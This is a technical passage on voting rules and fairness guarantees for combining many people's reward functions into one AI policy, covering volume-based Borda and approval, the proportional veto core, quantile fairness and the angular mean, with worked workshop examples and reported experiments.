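F_i(v) = (volume of the policies with J_i ≤ v) / (volume of the whole polytope)

The rank of a policy π for person i is then F_i(J_i(π)), which runs from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best. This rank is the probability that π is at least as good for person i as a policy drawn uniformly at random from the polytope. Halpern and colleagues similarly describe the ordinary Borda count as a response's chance of beating a randomly drawn response.

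The same approach works whether the options form a short list or a polytope. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should consent to, and measures a set of options by its share of the list or of the polytope's volume.

For a simple example, suppose a workshop organiser has to divide the time between presentations (A), discussions (B) and social events (C). There are three participants, and each cares about only one of these activities. Suksompong and Teh, in *Voting in Divisible Settings*, call this kind of problem fair mixing: each voter approves some of the candidates, and their utility is the total share that goes to those candidates. The possible policies form a triangle, and the first participant's return is p_A, the share of time spent on presentations. The policies with p_A above v form a smaller copy of the triangle.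 Its sides are 1 − v times as long, so its area is (1 − v)² times as large, and

F(v) = 1 − (1 − v)²

For this participant, a policy that spends half the time on presentations beats 75 percent of all policies, and one that spends a third of the time on them beats 56 percent.

### Why the density has a single peak

The slope of F_i at v is the density f_i(v), which is proportional to the size of the slice of the polytope where person i's return is exactly v. In the workshop example, the slices are line segments parallel to one side of the triangle. They are longest at v = 0 and shrink to a point at v = 1, so the density is 2(1 − v). For someone who values the three activities at 1, ½ and 0, the longest slice is at v = ½, where it passes through the corner for the activity valued at ½.

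The density can't have two separate peaks. Because the polytope is convex, the midpoint between any point in one slice and any point in another lies in the slice halfway between them. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality then implies that the halfway slice is at least as large as the smaller of the two, which rules out a dip between peaks.

F_i therefore gets steeper up to the peak of the density and flatter after it, so it is usually S-shaped. This matters for computation because the kind of compromise that scores well depends on whether F_i is steep or flat.

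### Plurality, approval and Borda

Alamdari and colleagues adapt three voting rules to the polytope:

- *Plurality* chooses the policy that is optimal for the most people, meaning that F_i(J_i(π)) = 1.
- *α-approval* chooses the policy that the most people approve, where person i approves π if F_i(J_i(π)) ≥ α.
- *Borda* chooses the policy with the highest total rank, Σ_i F_i(J_i(π)).

At α = 0.9, a person approves a policy if they prefer it to at least 90 percent of all policies, so they approve their top 10 percent. (Alamdari and colleagues write "top α fraction", but their formula has the meaning given here.) The cut-off is the same percentile for everyone, regardless of which policies they would actually find acceptable. In Dong and colleagues' model, each person reports their own cut-off as well as their utilities.

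In the workshop example, the three rules choose different policies:

| Share of time for A, B, C | Rank for each participant | Borda score | Approvals at α = 0.75 | Plurality votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 1.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Borda picks the equal mix, with a score of 5/3. Approval at 0.75 gives a three-way tie among the half-half mixes of two activities, each of which leaves one participant with nothing. Plurality also gives a three-way tie, among the single activities.

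The result of approval voting depends heavily on α. Up to α = 5/9, all three participants approve the equal mix. Between 5/9 and 3/4, a policy can get at most two approvals, and above 3/4 at most one. Ties are also common. At α = 0.6, a participant needs about 37 percent of the time to approve a policy, so once two participants approve, the rule doesn't determine who gets the remaining 26 percent. Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing a Pareto optimal policy from the tied ones, such as the one with the highest sum of returns. That doesn't break the tie here, because every policy in this triangle is Pareto optimal and has the same sum.

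Borda doesn't always divide the workshop among the activities. Suppose instead that each participant dislikes one activity and is equally happy with the other two. The first participant's return is then 1 − p_A, and F(v) = v². The equal mix gives everyone a return of ⅔ and has a Borda score of 4/3. A workshop of only presentations scores 2, because it is ideal for two participants and the worst possible for the third. Under Borda, one participant therefore spends the whole workshop on the activity they dislike, while the Nash and max-min objectives both choose the equal mix.

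The division of time also depends on group size. If each participant in the original example stands for a group, and the groups make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the attendees, Borda gives their favourite activities 61, 35 and 3 percent of the time. The Nash objective gives them 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the utilitarian objective gives all the time to the largest group's favourite.

### How volume reflects strength of preference

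A ranking of all policies contains more information than a ranking of three responses, because it includes mixtures of those responses. In Zhong and colleagues' example, two equal groups value responses A, B and C at (1, b, 0) and (0, b, 1). Comparisons between the three responses don't determine b, but the volume version of Borda depends on it.

In this triangle, for each group, "always B" beats exactly a share b of all policies. If b is 0.9, its Borda score is 1.8, and it wins. If b is 0.1, its score is 0.2, and the policy that chooses between A and C by coin toss wins with 1.44. But finding these ranks requires knowing each group's rewards up to scale and zero point, and anonymous pooled comparisons don't provide that information.

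Someone who barely cares which policy is chosen still counts as much as everyone else, as also happens when everyone's returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

### How duplicates and large problems affect volume

Because a policy's rank depends on the volume of the other policies, it also depends on how the actions are described. Suppose the workshop can hold presentations in either of two rooms, and nobody cares which. If we count these as two actions, A and A′, the participants can still get the same returns as before. But the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and a random policy spends half the time on presentations on average. For the participant who likes presentations, F(v) becomes 3v² − 2v³. For the other two, it becomes 1 − (1 − v)³.

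Giving each activity a third of the time now beats only 26 percent of policies for the first participant, but 70 percent for the others. Borda no longer chooses this equal mix and instead splits the time between discussions and social events, for a score of 1.75. This policy has no presentations, so adding a second room leaves the first participant with nothing.

This follows from giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Treating A and A′ as one action would restore the original result, but grouping a language model's paraphrases in the same way again requires a measure of similarity.

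Volume also becomes less informative as the number of actions grows. Suppose a model can give 1,000 responses to a prompt, and a person values half of them at 1 and the other half at 0. The returns of random policies cluster around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. A policy with a return of 0.55 therefore beats 99.9 percent of all policies, so Borda gives it almost the same score as a policy with a return of 1. At α = 0.9, the person approves any policy with a return of at least 0.52.

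Raising α would make approval more demanding, but α would have to be extremely close to 1. Fewer than one random policy in 10³⁰ has a return of 0.7 or more, so sampling random policies could not find that threshold. This seems to be a serious obstacle to applying these rules directly to language models. A developer could draw the comparison policies from another distribution, such as one centred on the reference policy, but people's ranks would then depend on that choice.

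### How hard is it to find the winner?

With a single state, plurality is the simplest of the three rules, since the developer only has to count how many people have each action as a favourite. With many states, it is hard even to approximate. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy whose number of votes is within a factor much smaller than √n of the maximum, where n is the number of people (for 10,000 people, √n is 100).

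The proof represents people as dots and conflicts between them as lines. Each line becomes a state with two actions, one wanted by the person at each end. A policy is optimal for someone only if it chooses the action they want in every one of their states, so no policy can be optimal for two people joined by a line. Finding the plurality winner therefore means finding the largest set of dots with no lines between them, which is the maximum independent set problem. Johan Håstad had already proved that this problem is hard to approximate.

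In this construction, the next state is random and doesn't depend on the action, so the hardness doesn't come from complicated dynamics. A language model that answers separate prompts fits the same pattern, with each prompt as a state.

For α-approval, the difficulty of finding the winner depends on α. The problem is NP-hard for any α above 7/8, so an efficient algorithm for it would imply P = NP. The proof uses people who each care about two yes-or-no decisions. If v₁ and v₂ are the probabilities that a policy makes each decision the way a person wants, the possible pairs fill a square, and the person's return is v₁ + v₂. The pairs with v₁ + v₂ above 3/2 form a triangle in one corner, with an area of 1/8. To beat more than 7/8 of policies, a policy must therefore make each decision the person's way more than half the time. Rounding its probabilities then gives yes-or-no answers, and choosing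 those answers to satisfy as many people as possible is a version of MAX-2SAT, a known hard problem.

When α is at most 1/e (about 37 percent), the winner is a policy that everyone approves, because some policy always beats at least that share of all policies under every person's reward function. Linear programming can find such a policy efficiently once the volumes are known. These results leave open how hard the problem is for α between 1/e and 7/8.

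Alamdari and colleagues also left the complexity of Borda open, and it still appears to be unresolved. They suspect that it is NP-hard, because each F_i is S-shaped and Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, proved that maximising a sum of S-shaped functions over a convex set is NP-hard in general. Where F_i is getting steeper, partly satisfying a person earns few points, so the best policy may either do a lot for them or give up on them. Finding that policy can mean searching through many combinations of people to give up on. This doesn't prove that Borda is NP-hard, because the F_i all come from the same polytope and might have structure that makes the problem easier.

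An approximate answer is easier to get. If each of n people prefers a policy to at least 1/e of all policies, its Borda score is at least n/e. No score can exceed n, so this policy achieves at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the maximum.

### Algorithms that work in practice

All of these methods except plurality start by estimating F_i. Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan showed in 1991 that a randomised algorithm can efficiently approximate the volume of a convex body to any desired accuracy. To find the return that a policy needs for α-approval, the developer guesses a value v, estimates the share of the polytope with J_i ≤ v, and adjusts the guess. Each step halves the range of possible thresholds, so ten steps reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original width.

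Alamdari and colleagues used a simpler method in their simulation. They sampled 500,000 random policies, computed each person's return from each one, and fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to the results. Choosing random action probabilities separately in each state doesn't generally spread the policies evenly over the polytope, so the sampling must be done carefully.

Once the thresholds are known, a mixed-integer linear program can find the approval winner. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables have to be whole numbers. With returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and t_i as the return that person i needs in order to approve, the program is:

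maximise Σ_i a_i, subject to a_i · t_i ≤ J_i(π) for every person i, with each a_i equal to 0 or 1

The policy can be any point in the polytope. Setting a_i = 1 counts person i's approval and requires person i's return to be at least t_i, a requirement that is dropped when a_i = 0. In the workshop example at α = 0.75, every t_i is ½, so at most two of the a_i can be 1. The program has only one yes-or-no variable per person, regardless of the number of states, so it can be practical even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Plurality uses the same program with t_i = 1.

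For Borda, the program divides each person's range of returns into steps of size ε. A binary variable for each step records whether the policy's return for that person reaches it, and reaching step k adds F_i(kε) − F_i((k − 1)ε) points. The points add up to the policy's rank for that person, calculated from the return rounded down to a multiple of ε. With ten people and ε = 0.05, the program has 200 binary variables.

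Rounding can change the winner. With ε = 0.25 in the workshop example, the program rounds a share of ⅓ down to ¼, so it gives one activity half the time and the others a quarter each. That policy has a Borda score of 1.625, slightly below the maximum of 1.667. The loss can be much larger when F_i rises steeply within a single step, as in the example with 1,000 responses, so the method does not guarantee a score within a fraction ε of the maximum.

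Udell and Boyd's branch-and-bound method is another way to maximise a sum of S-shaped functions. It replaces each curve with the lowest concave curve that lies above it, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives an upper limit on the best score. It then divides the range of possible returns into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation, discarding pieces that can't contain the best policy. The method can take exponential time in the worst case, but works well for problems with few linear constraints. An occupancy polytope has a flow constraint for every state, so the method is unlikely to work well unless the environment is small.

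The Borda winner is much easier to find if it gives everyone a return at or above the peak of their density. Every F_i is concave in that region, so the total score is concave and standard convex optimisation can find the maximum efficiently. In the original workshop example, the density peaks at 0 for everyone, so this condition always holds.

Alamdari and colleagues used this shortcut in their simulation. They first checked that some policy gave everyone at least their peak return, then approximated each F_i by a concave curve made of straight pieces, which turned the problem into a linear program. With 243 states, six actions and ten people, every voting rule ran in under ten minutes, although sampling the policies took up to two hours on 20 parallel processes. They say that going beyond thousands of people, states or actions will need better algorithms.

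The check shows that the concave region contains some policies, but the Borda winner may lie outside it. In the workshop with two rooms, for example, the density for the participant who likes presentations peaks at a return of ½, and for the other two it peaks at 0. The best policy in the concave region spends half the time on presentations and scores 1.66, while the true Borda winner has no presentations and scores 1.75. Here the shortcut misses the Borda winner, but its policy is far better for the participant who likes presentations.

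## What fairness can be guaranteed when policies are ranked by volume?

The Borda count adds up ranks, so it can leave one person with the policy they like least, as it did in one version of the workshop example. Ranking policies by volume can still support fairness guarantees. The proportional veto core lets each group of people veto a share of policies proportional to its size, and quantile fairness guarantees everyone the same minimum rank.

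### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

Hervé Moulin introduced the proportional veto core in 1981 for ordinary elections. Its principle is that x percent of the voters should be able to veto x percent of the options. Alamdari and colleagues apply it to policies by measuring volume. A group T of the n people blocks a policy π if everyone in T prefers every policy in some set B to π, and

vol(B) / vol(polytope) > 1 − |T|/n

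For example, 60 percent of people can block a policy if they all prefer the same 41 percent of policies to it. The core consists of the policies that no group can block.

A person alone can block any policy that ranks below 1/n for them. If 70 percent of people have the same preferences, they can block any policy that ranks below 0.7 for them. Everyone together can block a policy if there is a set of policies with positive volume that they all prefer to it, so policies in the core are at least close to Pareto optimal.

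In the earlier X-Y-Z example, group 1 is 80 percent of the population and group 2 is 20 percent. Their returns are (1, 0) from X, (0, 1) from Y and (0.7, 0.4) from Z, with group 1's listed first. Group 1 can block any policy it ranks below 0.8, and group 2 can block any policy it ranks below 0.2. The core therefore contains only the policies that choose Z between 71 and 82 percent of the time and X otherwise.

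None of the three welfare objectives yields a policy in this core. Group 2 can block the utilitarian policy, "always X", which gives group 2 nothing. It can also narrowly block the Nash policy, since that policy beats 18 percent of policies for group 2. Group 1 can block the max-min policy, which beats only 41 percent of policies for group 1.

### Why some policy always survives

Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, studied several parties, such as hospitals, that train one model together without sharing their data. They proved that the core is never empty if we allow a little slack, by adding a small number ε to the right-hand side of the blocking condition. Their proof is also an algorithm:

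1. The first person cuts away the policies they like least, with a volume just under 1/n of the whole polytope.
2. Each of the others in turn cuts the same volume from what is left, again removing the policies they like least.
3. After n cuts, a small region remains, and every policy in it is in the core.

To see why, suppose a group T could block a surviving policy π, using a set B of policies that everyone in T prefers to π. Nobody in T cut a policy from B, because they would have cut π first. T's cuts therefore all lie outside B and have a total volume of almost |T|/n. But B is so large that the volume outside it is smaller than that, which is a contradiction.

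Each person's return is linear on the polytope, so each cut is a linear constraint, J_i(π) ≥ v_i. The algorithm finds v_i by binary search, estimating a volume at each step. Alamdari and colleagues then choose the surviving policy with the highest total return. This policy is Pareto optimal, because any policy better for someone and worse for no one would also have survived the cuts and had a higher total.

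The order of the cuts can greatly affect the result. In the original workshop example, each of three participants likes one activity. If each cuts almost exactly a third of the triangle, the first participant's activity gets 18 percent of the time, the second's 24 percent and the third's 58 percent. The first participant uses their veto on policies that the others would have cut anyway, while the third chooses from what remains.

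All of these outcomes are in the core, which contains every policy that gives each activity between 18 and 58 percent of the time. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) shows that cores are often large in ordinary elections too. If voters rank the candidates at random, the core contains half the candidates on average. The core is therefore more useful for ruling policies out than for choosing one. The paper also presents a procedure that treats all voters alike. Any procedure that treats the three workshop participants alike and their activities alike must choose the equal mix.

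### A guarantee from the centroid

The core guarantees little to a person whose preferences nobody shares. With 1,000 people, it guarantees that person only a policy they prefer to 0.1 percent of all policies. Quantile fairness gives everyone the same guarantee, regardless of the number of people. A policy is q-quantile fair if every person prefers it to at least a share q of all policies, so that F_i(J_i(π)) ≥ q for all i.

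Alamdari and colleagues took this idea from research on dividing indivisible items, where Babichenko, Feldman, Holzman and Narayan guaranteed q = 1/(2e), about 18 percent, by assuming an open conjecture in combinatorics. For policies, Alamdari and colleagues prove a guarantee twice as large without that assumption. There is always some policy that everyone ranks above at least 1/e of all policies, about 37 percent.

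The proof uses the centroid of the polytope, which is the average of all its points. In 1960, Branko Grünbaum proved that if a flat cut passes through the centroid of a convex body in d dimensions, each side has at least this share of the volume:

(d / (d + 1))^d

The worst case is a pyramid cut through its centroid, parallel to its base. The centroid is 1/(d + 1) of the way up from the base, so the part above the cut is a copy of the pyramid scaled by d/(d + 1). Its share of the volume is (d/(d + 1))^d, which is ½ in one dimension, 4/9 in two and 27/64 in three, and falls towards 1/e as d grows.

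The polytope is convex, so its centroid lies inside it and corresponds to a policy. For any person i, the policies with the same return as the centroid form a flat slice through the centroid. By Grünbaum's inequality, the policies with lower returns for person i make up at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume, which is more than 1/e. The centroid doesn't depend on anyone's reward function, so the same policy gives everyone this guarantee.

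No better guarantee is possible in general. Suppose each of the three workshop participants dislikes a different activity and is equally happy with the other two. Any policy spends at least a third of the time on some activity, so the participant who dislikes that activity has a return of at most ⅔. Here F(v) = v², so this participant prefers the policy to at most 4/9 of all policies, which equals Grünbaum's bound for two dimensions.

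In Alamdari and colleagues' example, each person instead likes one action. With three actions, the equal mix beats 5/9 of policies for everyone, which is better than the bound. Their calculation gives 4/9 because it measures the share of policies that are better than the equal mix instead of the share that are worse. Reversing the rewards corrects the example, and the theorem still holds.

### Searching for the best guarantee

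The centroid doesn't depend on people's preferences. If all three participants most wanted a workshop of nothing but presentations, it would still give presentations only a third of the time. Alamdari and colleagues therefore look for the policy with the highest possible q, which they call max-quantile.

For a given q, they calculate the return t_i(q) that each person needs in order to prefer a policy to a share q of the others. They then use linear programming to check whether any policy meets every requirement:

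J_i(π) ≥ t_i(q) for every person i

If a policy can meet every participant's requirement at a given q, the search moves to a higher q, and otherwise to a lower one. In the original workshop example, each participant needs 29 percent of the time at q = 0.5, which is possible because the total is 88 percent. At q = 0.75 each needs half the time, which is impossible. Continuing to halve the interval leads to q = 5/9 and the equal mix.

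Finding a policy that reaches the highest q is much easier than finding the approval winner, because it doesn't require choosing which people to satisfy. If several policies reach the highest q, choosing the one with the largest sum of returns ensures Pareto optimality. Summing returns requires a common scale, but the sum is used only to choose among policies that already meet the guarantee.

The earlier argument for 1/e works for any q, so a guarantee of q secures at least q times the highest possible Borda score. The actual score may be much closer to the maximum. For example, when each participant dislikes one activity, the equal mix guarantees only 4/9 but has two-thirds of the highest possible Borda score.

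Max-quantile is the max-min objective applied to ranks. In the X-Y-Z example, it chooses Z 88 percent of the time and Y 12 percent, which beats 54 percent of policies for each group. Rescaling group 2's rewards doesn't change this result, but neither does changing the size of the groups. If 99 people want action A and one person wants action B, max-quantile chooses each action half the time. The veto core requires A 99 percent of the time. That seems more reasonable unless the one person has far more at stake, which ranks don't measure.

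### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues compared these rules in the warehouse simulation described earlier, which they based on problems such as food inspection. Each of the five warehouses is normal, risky or having an incident, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step, the system inspects one warehouse or none, so there are six actions. Inspection returns a warehouse to normal. An uninspected warehouse that is normal or risky has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 of getting one stage worse.

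In the version with five people, each cared about a different warehouse, and a random factor between 0.25 and 5 scaled each person's losses. In a second version, ten people cared about random sets of warehouses, and the factor ranged from 0.25 to 10.

The table shows average results over ten random instances, with each person's return rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A lower Gini index means more equal returns. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so higher is better.

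| Rule | Gini, five people | Nash welfare, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Max-min | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |

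With five people, max-quantile and Borda did about equally well. With ten, max-quantile gave more equal returns and Borda had slightly higher Nash welfare, though that difference was small compared with the variation between instances. The experiment did not include the veto core.

The large gap between the volume-based rules and the two welfare objectives is harder to interpret, because the utilitarian and max-min policies were optimized for the raw returns, including the random factors. The researchers rescaled returns only to report the results, and they did not test welfare objectives computed from rescaled returns.

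Such a test could well have removed most of the gap in the five-person version. If everyone's F_i has the same shape after rescaling, max-quantile and max-min on rescaled returns choose the same policy. The five people differed mainly in how quickly their warehouses deteriorated, so their curves were probably similar. The experiment therefore shows that ignoring arbitrary scales helps, but it doesn't show that measuring volume works better than rescaling.

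### When an action is listed twice

These guarantees, like the results of the volume version of the Borda count, depend on how the developer describes the actions. In the original workshop example, listing two identical presentation rooms as separate actions led Borda to drop presentations altogether. The same change makes max-quantile choose presentations more often, 53 percent of the time instead of 33.

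Random policies now include more presentations, so the participant who likes them needs more of them to reach the same rank, while the other two need less of their own activities. With ten identical rooms, presentations would take up 86 percent of the time. Adding the second room barely changes the guarantee, which falls from 56 to 55 percent, so the guarantee doesn't show that two participants are much worse off.

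Adding a second room also changes the veto core. To be in the core, a policy must give presentations at least 18 percent of the time with one room and at least 39 percent with two. With two rooms, the participant who likes presentations can therefore veto the equal mix.

Merging exact copies would undo these changes, but a language model's near-copies are as hard to group here as they were for the Borda count.

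### From volumes to samples

Volume is also impractical to compute for a language model, because the policy space has a dimension for almost every possible response. Chaudhury and colleagues consider the exact cuts intractable for neural networks. Their practical algorithm trains one model in the usual way, generates variants that improve it for each party, and lets the parties eliminate variants in turn.

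The test used image classification with 100 parties whose images were rotated by different amounts. When the parties' data were most similar, the chosen model beat at least 95 percent of the candidates for every party, compared with 88 percent for standard training. The total benefit was about the same for both. But the candidates were mostly these variants, so the result is weak evidence of how the model ranks among all possible models.

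Even if developers could compute the volumes, the 1/e guarantee would mean little for a language model. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, half of which a person likes, a policy needs a return of only about 0.495 to beat 37 percent of policies, and choosing responses at random gives 0.5. Most possible responses are gibberish, so a policy could meet the guarantee while producing mostly gibberish.

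*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) replaces volume with a probability distribution over statements, such as the output of a language model. A group's veto then covers a share of what the model is likely to write. The paper's algorithm samples a list of statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes that person's least favourite remaining statement until one is left. With high probability, the result is in the core with slack ε. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of people. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

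The worst-case formula still requires about 10,800 statements for ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence. Finding everyone's least favourites by comparing two statements at a time would take about 58 million comparisons, so in practice a reward model for each person would have to supply most of the comparisons.

Much smaller samples worked in their experiments, in which GPT-5 mini simulated 100 people ranking 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each voting rule used only 20 people and 20 statements. The researchers measured how much slack the chosen statement needed to be in the core for all 100 people and statements. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for Ianovski and Kondratev's procedure, 0.0075 for Borda and 0.087 for plurality. A randomly chosen statement needed 0.061, less than plurality's choice. On trust in institutions, a random statement needed only 0.007, so being close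 to the core can be a weak test of common ground.

Asking GPT to write a new compromise statement worked well for the mixed population but poorly for an all-conservative group. On abortion, a statement written without information about that group needed a slack of 0.28. Giving GPT descriptions of 20 of the group's members reduced the slack to 0.11, still far above the 0.0013 for Ianovski and Kondratev's procedure.

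Sampling doesn't remove the dependence on duplicates, but Chooi and colleagues argue that it can be useful to keep. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority, and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable. A rule that ignores duplicates treats this as a choice between two options, so a slight majority can choose the insulting summary. Under the veto core, even a small minority can block that summary, because they prefer 99 of the 100 summaries to it.

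The argument depends on people accepting the distribution. If the population is split evenly between two statements, and the model produces one of them 51 percent of the time, only that one is in the core when the slack is small. The distribution can be made less arbitrary by picking a person at random and having a model write a statement from that person's point of view, as Chooi and colleagues did in their experiments. The number of near-copies of a statement then roughly reflects how many people hold that view, although the model may still represent some people's views better than others'.

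## Can one fixed policy give each group its proportional share of influence?

The proportional veto core lets a group rule out policies in proportion to its size. A more direct demand is that each group should get its way on a share of the system's decisions proportional to its size. A single fixed rule can meet this demand under some conditions, but the usual way of combining people's reward functions does not.

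### Shares of agreement

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that repeatedly ranks batches of items, such as patients waiting for a kidney or candidate responses to a prompt. Each item has a list of features x and gets the score θ·x, where θ is a list of weights that stays the same for every batch. Group i makes up a share α_i of the population and has its own preferred weights θ_i. The rule is proportional in the long run if, for every group i, it orders at least a share α_i of all pairs of items the way that group would.

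Suppose 70 percent of people want formal answers, 30 percent want casual ones, and the two groups disagree about every pair of answers. A proportional rule then has to match the majority's preference on 70 percent of pairs and the minority's on 30 percent. A rule that equalised agreement across the groups, or applied the max-min objective to it, would match each group's preference on half the pairs.

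Proportionality counts every pair of answers equally, so a trivial difference between two answers matters as much as a large one. It also counts pairs that nobody disputes. If the two groups agreed about 80 percent of pairs, the minority would have more than its share even if it lost every dispute.

### Why averaging the weights fails

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used data from Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people judged dilemmas about self-driving cars. It estimated each person's weights and averaged them. When rewards are linear, the averaged weights give the population's average reward function, which is the utilitarian target.

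Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed how badly averaging can treat a minority. In the example, the majority is 70% of people and has weights θ, while the other 30% have weights −θ. The average is 0.7θ − 0.3θ = 0.4θ. Multiplying every score by 0.4 doesn't change the order of the items, so the rule ranks every pair as the majority does, and the minority never gets the order it prefers.

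The minority also gets less than its share when the groups are not complete opposites. If the angle between their weights is 90 degrees, a 30 percent minority wins 26 percent of the disputed pairs, and at 150 degrees it wins 13 percent.

Averaging works better for dividing a budget. If 70 percent of people want to spend everything on parks and 30 percent want to spend everything on libraries, the average is a proportional 70–30 split. That average is itself the outcome, whereas average weights still have to be turned into a ranking, which depends only on the weights' direction. Suksompong and Teh report that the average rule satisfies most of the properties researchers have studied for such budget problems, although people can gain by misreporting.

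### The angular mean

Baharav and colleagues average directions instead. Their angular mean is the θ that minimises

Σ_i α_i · angle(θ, θ_i)²

With two groups, it starts at the majority's weights and turns towards the minority's. The fraction of the angle it turns equals the minority's share of the population. In the example, that share is 30%, so it turns 54 of the 180 degrees.

The angle between two rules' weights measures how often the rules disagree. Whether a rule prefers item x to item y depends on which side of a plane the difference x − y falls, and the plane is perpendicular to the rule's weights. Two rules disagree when x − y falls between their planes. If all directions of x − y are equally likely, the share of pairs on which they disagree is the angle divided by 180°. A rule 54° from the majority and 126° from the minority therefore agrees with the majority on about 70 percent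 of pairs and with the minority on about 30 percent.

Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is never more than (1 − α_i) · 180° from any group's weights, however many groups and features there are. Every group therefore gets at least its proportional share in the long run. The proof is by contradiction. With angles in radians, suppose the angular mean is at an angle l from θ_i, and l is greater than (1 − α_i)π. Turn the rule by 2πα_i along the circle through both, away from θ_i, so that it approaches θ_i from the other side. The third side of a triangle on a sphere is no longer than that of a flat triangle with the same two sides and the same angle between them, which limits how far the rule can end up from the other groups. At a minimum, a small turn can't reduce the sum of squared angles, and this condition cancels the terms that depend on the other groups' directions. The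 sum then changes by at most

4πα_i · ( (1 − α_i)π − l )

This is negative, so the original rule did not minimise the sum.

When the groups are completely opposed, the compromise rule can only be 54 degrees from the majority's weights if it uses a feature that neither group cares about, such as length. It could put a weight of 0.59 on formality and 0.81 on length. The minority then wins when the casual answer is sufficiently longer, which happens mostly when the two answers barely differ in formality. If we weight each pair by that difference, the minority wins only about 21 percent of the total.

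Agreement about pairs also doesn't guarantee a group a proportional share of the top places. A language model that scored many candidate responses with these weights and returned the highest-scoring one would nearly always give a long, formal answer. Baharav and colleagues leave decisions other than ranking to future work.

### When items are not spherically symmetric

The theorem assumes that the distribution of items is spherically symmetric, meaning that it looks the same from every direction. Independent, normally distributed features with equal spread satisfy this. Baharav and colleagues also give percentiles of independent features as an example, but those fill a cube, so they meet the assumption only approximately.

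The guarantee can fail when features are correlated. If formal answers are nearly always longer, a rule that rewards both formality and length picks the answer the majority prefers almost every time. When the correlated features follow a normal distribution, a change of coordinates restores the symmetry, but only if the developer knows the correlations and they stay the same after release.

Small errors in the weights do less damage. If items are spherically symmetric, using a rule within 9 degrees of the angular mean, instead of the angular mean itself, lowers any group's agreement by at most 5 percentage points. This helps because no formula gives the angular mean directly. Numerical methods usually find it by starting from the ordinary average, but they can fail to converge.

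### Proportional within every batch

Long-run proportionality allows the majority to win every pair in one batch if the minority does better in others. No fixed linear rule can avoid all batches in which one group loses every pair. Suppose two-thirds of people want formal answers and one-third want casual ones, and a batch contains four responses, A to D, that differ only in formality and are labeled from most to least formal. A linear rule that gives formality any weight ranks them A, B, C, D or the reverse, so one group loses all six pairs.

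Other batches can't make up for this. The two groups disagree about every pair, so their agreements always add up to the number of pairs, as do their entitlements. No batch can therefore give both groups more than their share. If we divide the worse-served group's agreement in each batch by its entitlement, the average over batches must be below 1. Baharav and colleagues prove that this happens for some population at every batch size of three or more, even when everyone's entitlement is a whole number of pairs.

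The gap between this average and the long-run level shrinks as batches grow, whatever the distribution of items. With n groups and m items per batch, it is at most

(1/α_min) · √( log n / (2⌊m/2⌋) )

where α_min is the smallest group's share and ⌊m/2⌋ is half of m, rounded down. Quadrupling the batch size roughly halves this bound. For groups of 70 and 30 percent, it is 0.88 with ten items and 0.28 with 100, so it promises little for the handful of responses that a language model might compare.

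A rule that adapts to each batch can do better. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) proposes the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, which ranks the Borda winner first, removes it, and reduces each group's weight according to how much that group contributed to the winner's score. It then repeats these steps with the remaining items. In the example with four responses, A comes first. Its score comes entirely from the majority, so the majority's weight falls far enough that D comes next, followed by B and C. The ranking A, D, B, C agrees with the majority about four pairs and with the minority about two, exactly in proportion to their sizes.

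Lederer proves that people with identical rankings always get their share of the pairs, rounded down to a whole number. If a group's members have different rankings, their average agreement is guaranteed to reach only about a quarter of the group's share. The rule is also inconsistent, because the order of two items can depend on what else is in the batch.

### Tests on three data sets

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on people's choices about self-driving cars, kidney transplants and food donations. They estimated weights for 137 countries in the car data, 404 people in the kidney data and 19 people in the food data, and treated each country or person as a separate group of equal size. They then ranked 2,000 random batches of ten items.

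On the original data, the rules performed almost identically. The worst-served voter agreed with about 81 percent of pairwise rankings in the car data, 33 percent in the kidney data and 58 percent in the food data, far above the proportional share of 1/n. The ordinary and angular means were at most 1.2 degrees apart. People's views were fairly similar. In the car data, the researchers had also pooled everyone within each country, which hides disagreement among people in the same country.

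To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only two features from each data set, the pair that made the angles between voters vary most. For the kidney data, these were past alcoholism and criminal record. The table shows the worst-served voter's long-run agreement divided by their proportional share, so a value below 1 violates proportionality.

| Rule | Cars | Kidneys | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
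| Ordinary mean | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Geometric median | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Angular mean | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Borda, applied to each batch | 4.5 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 30 | 76 | 5.7 |

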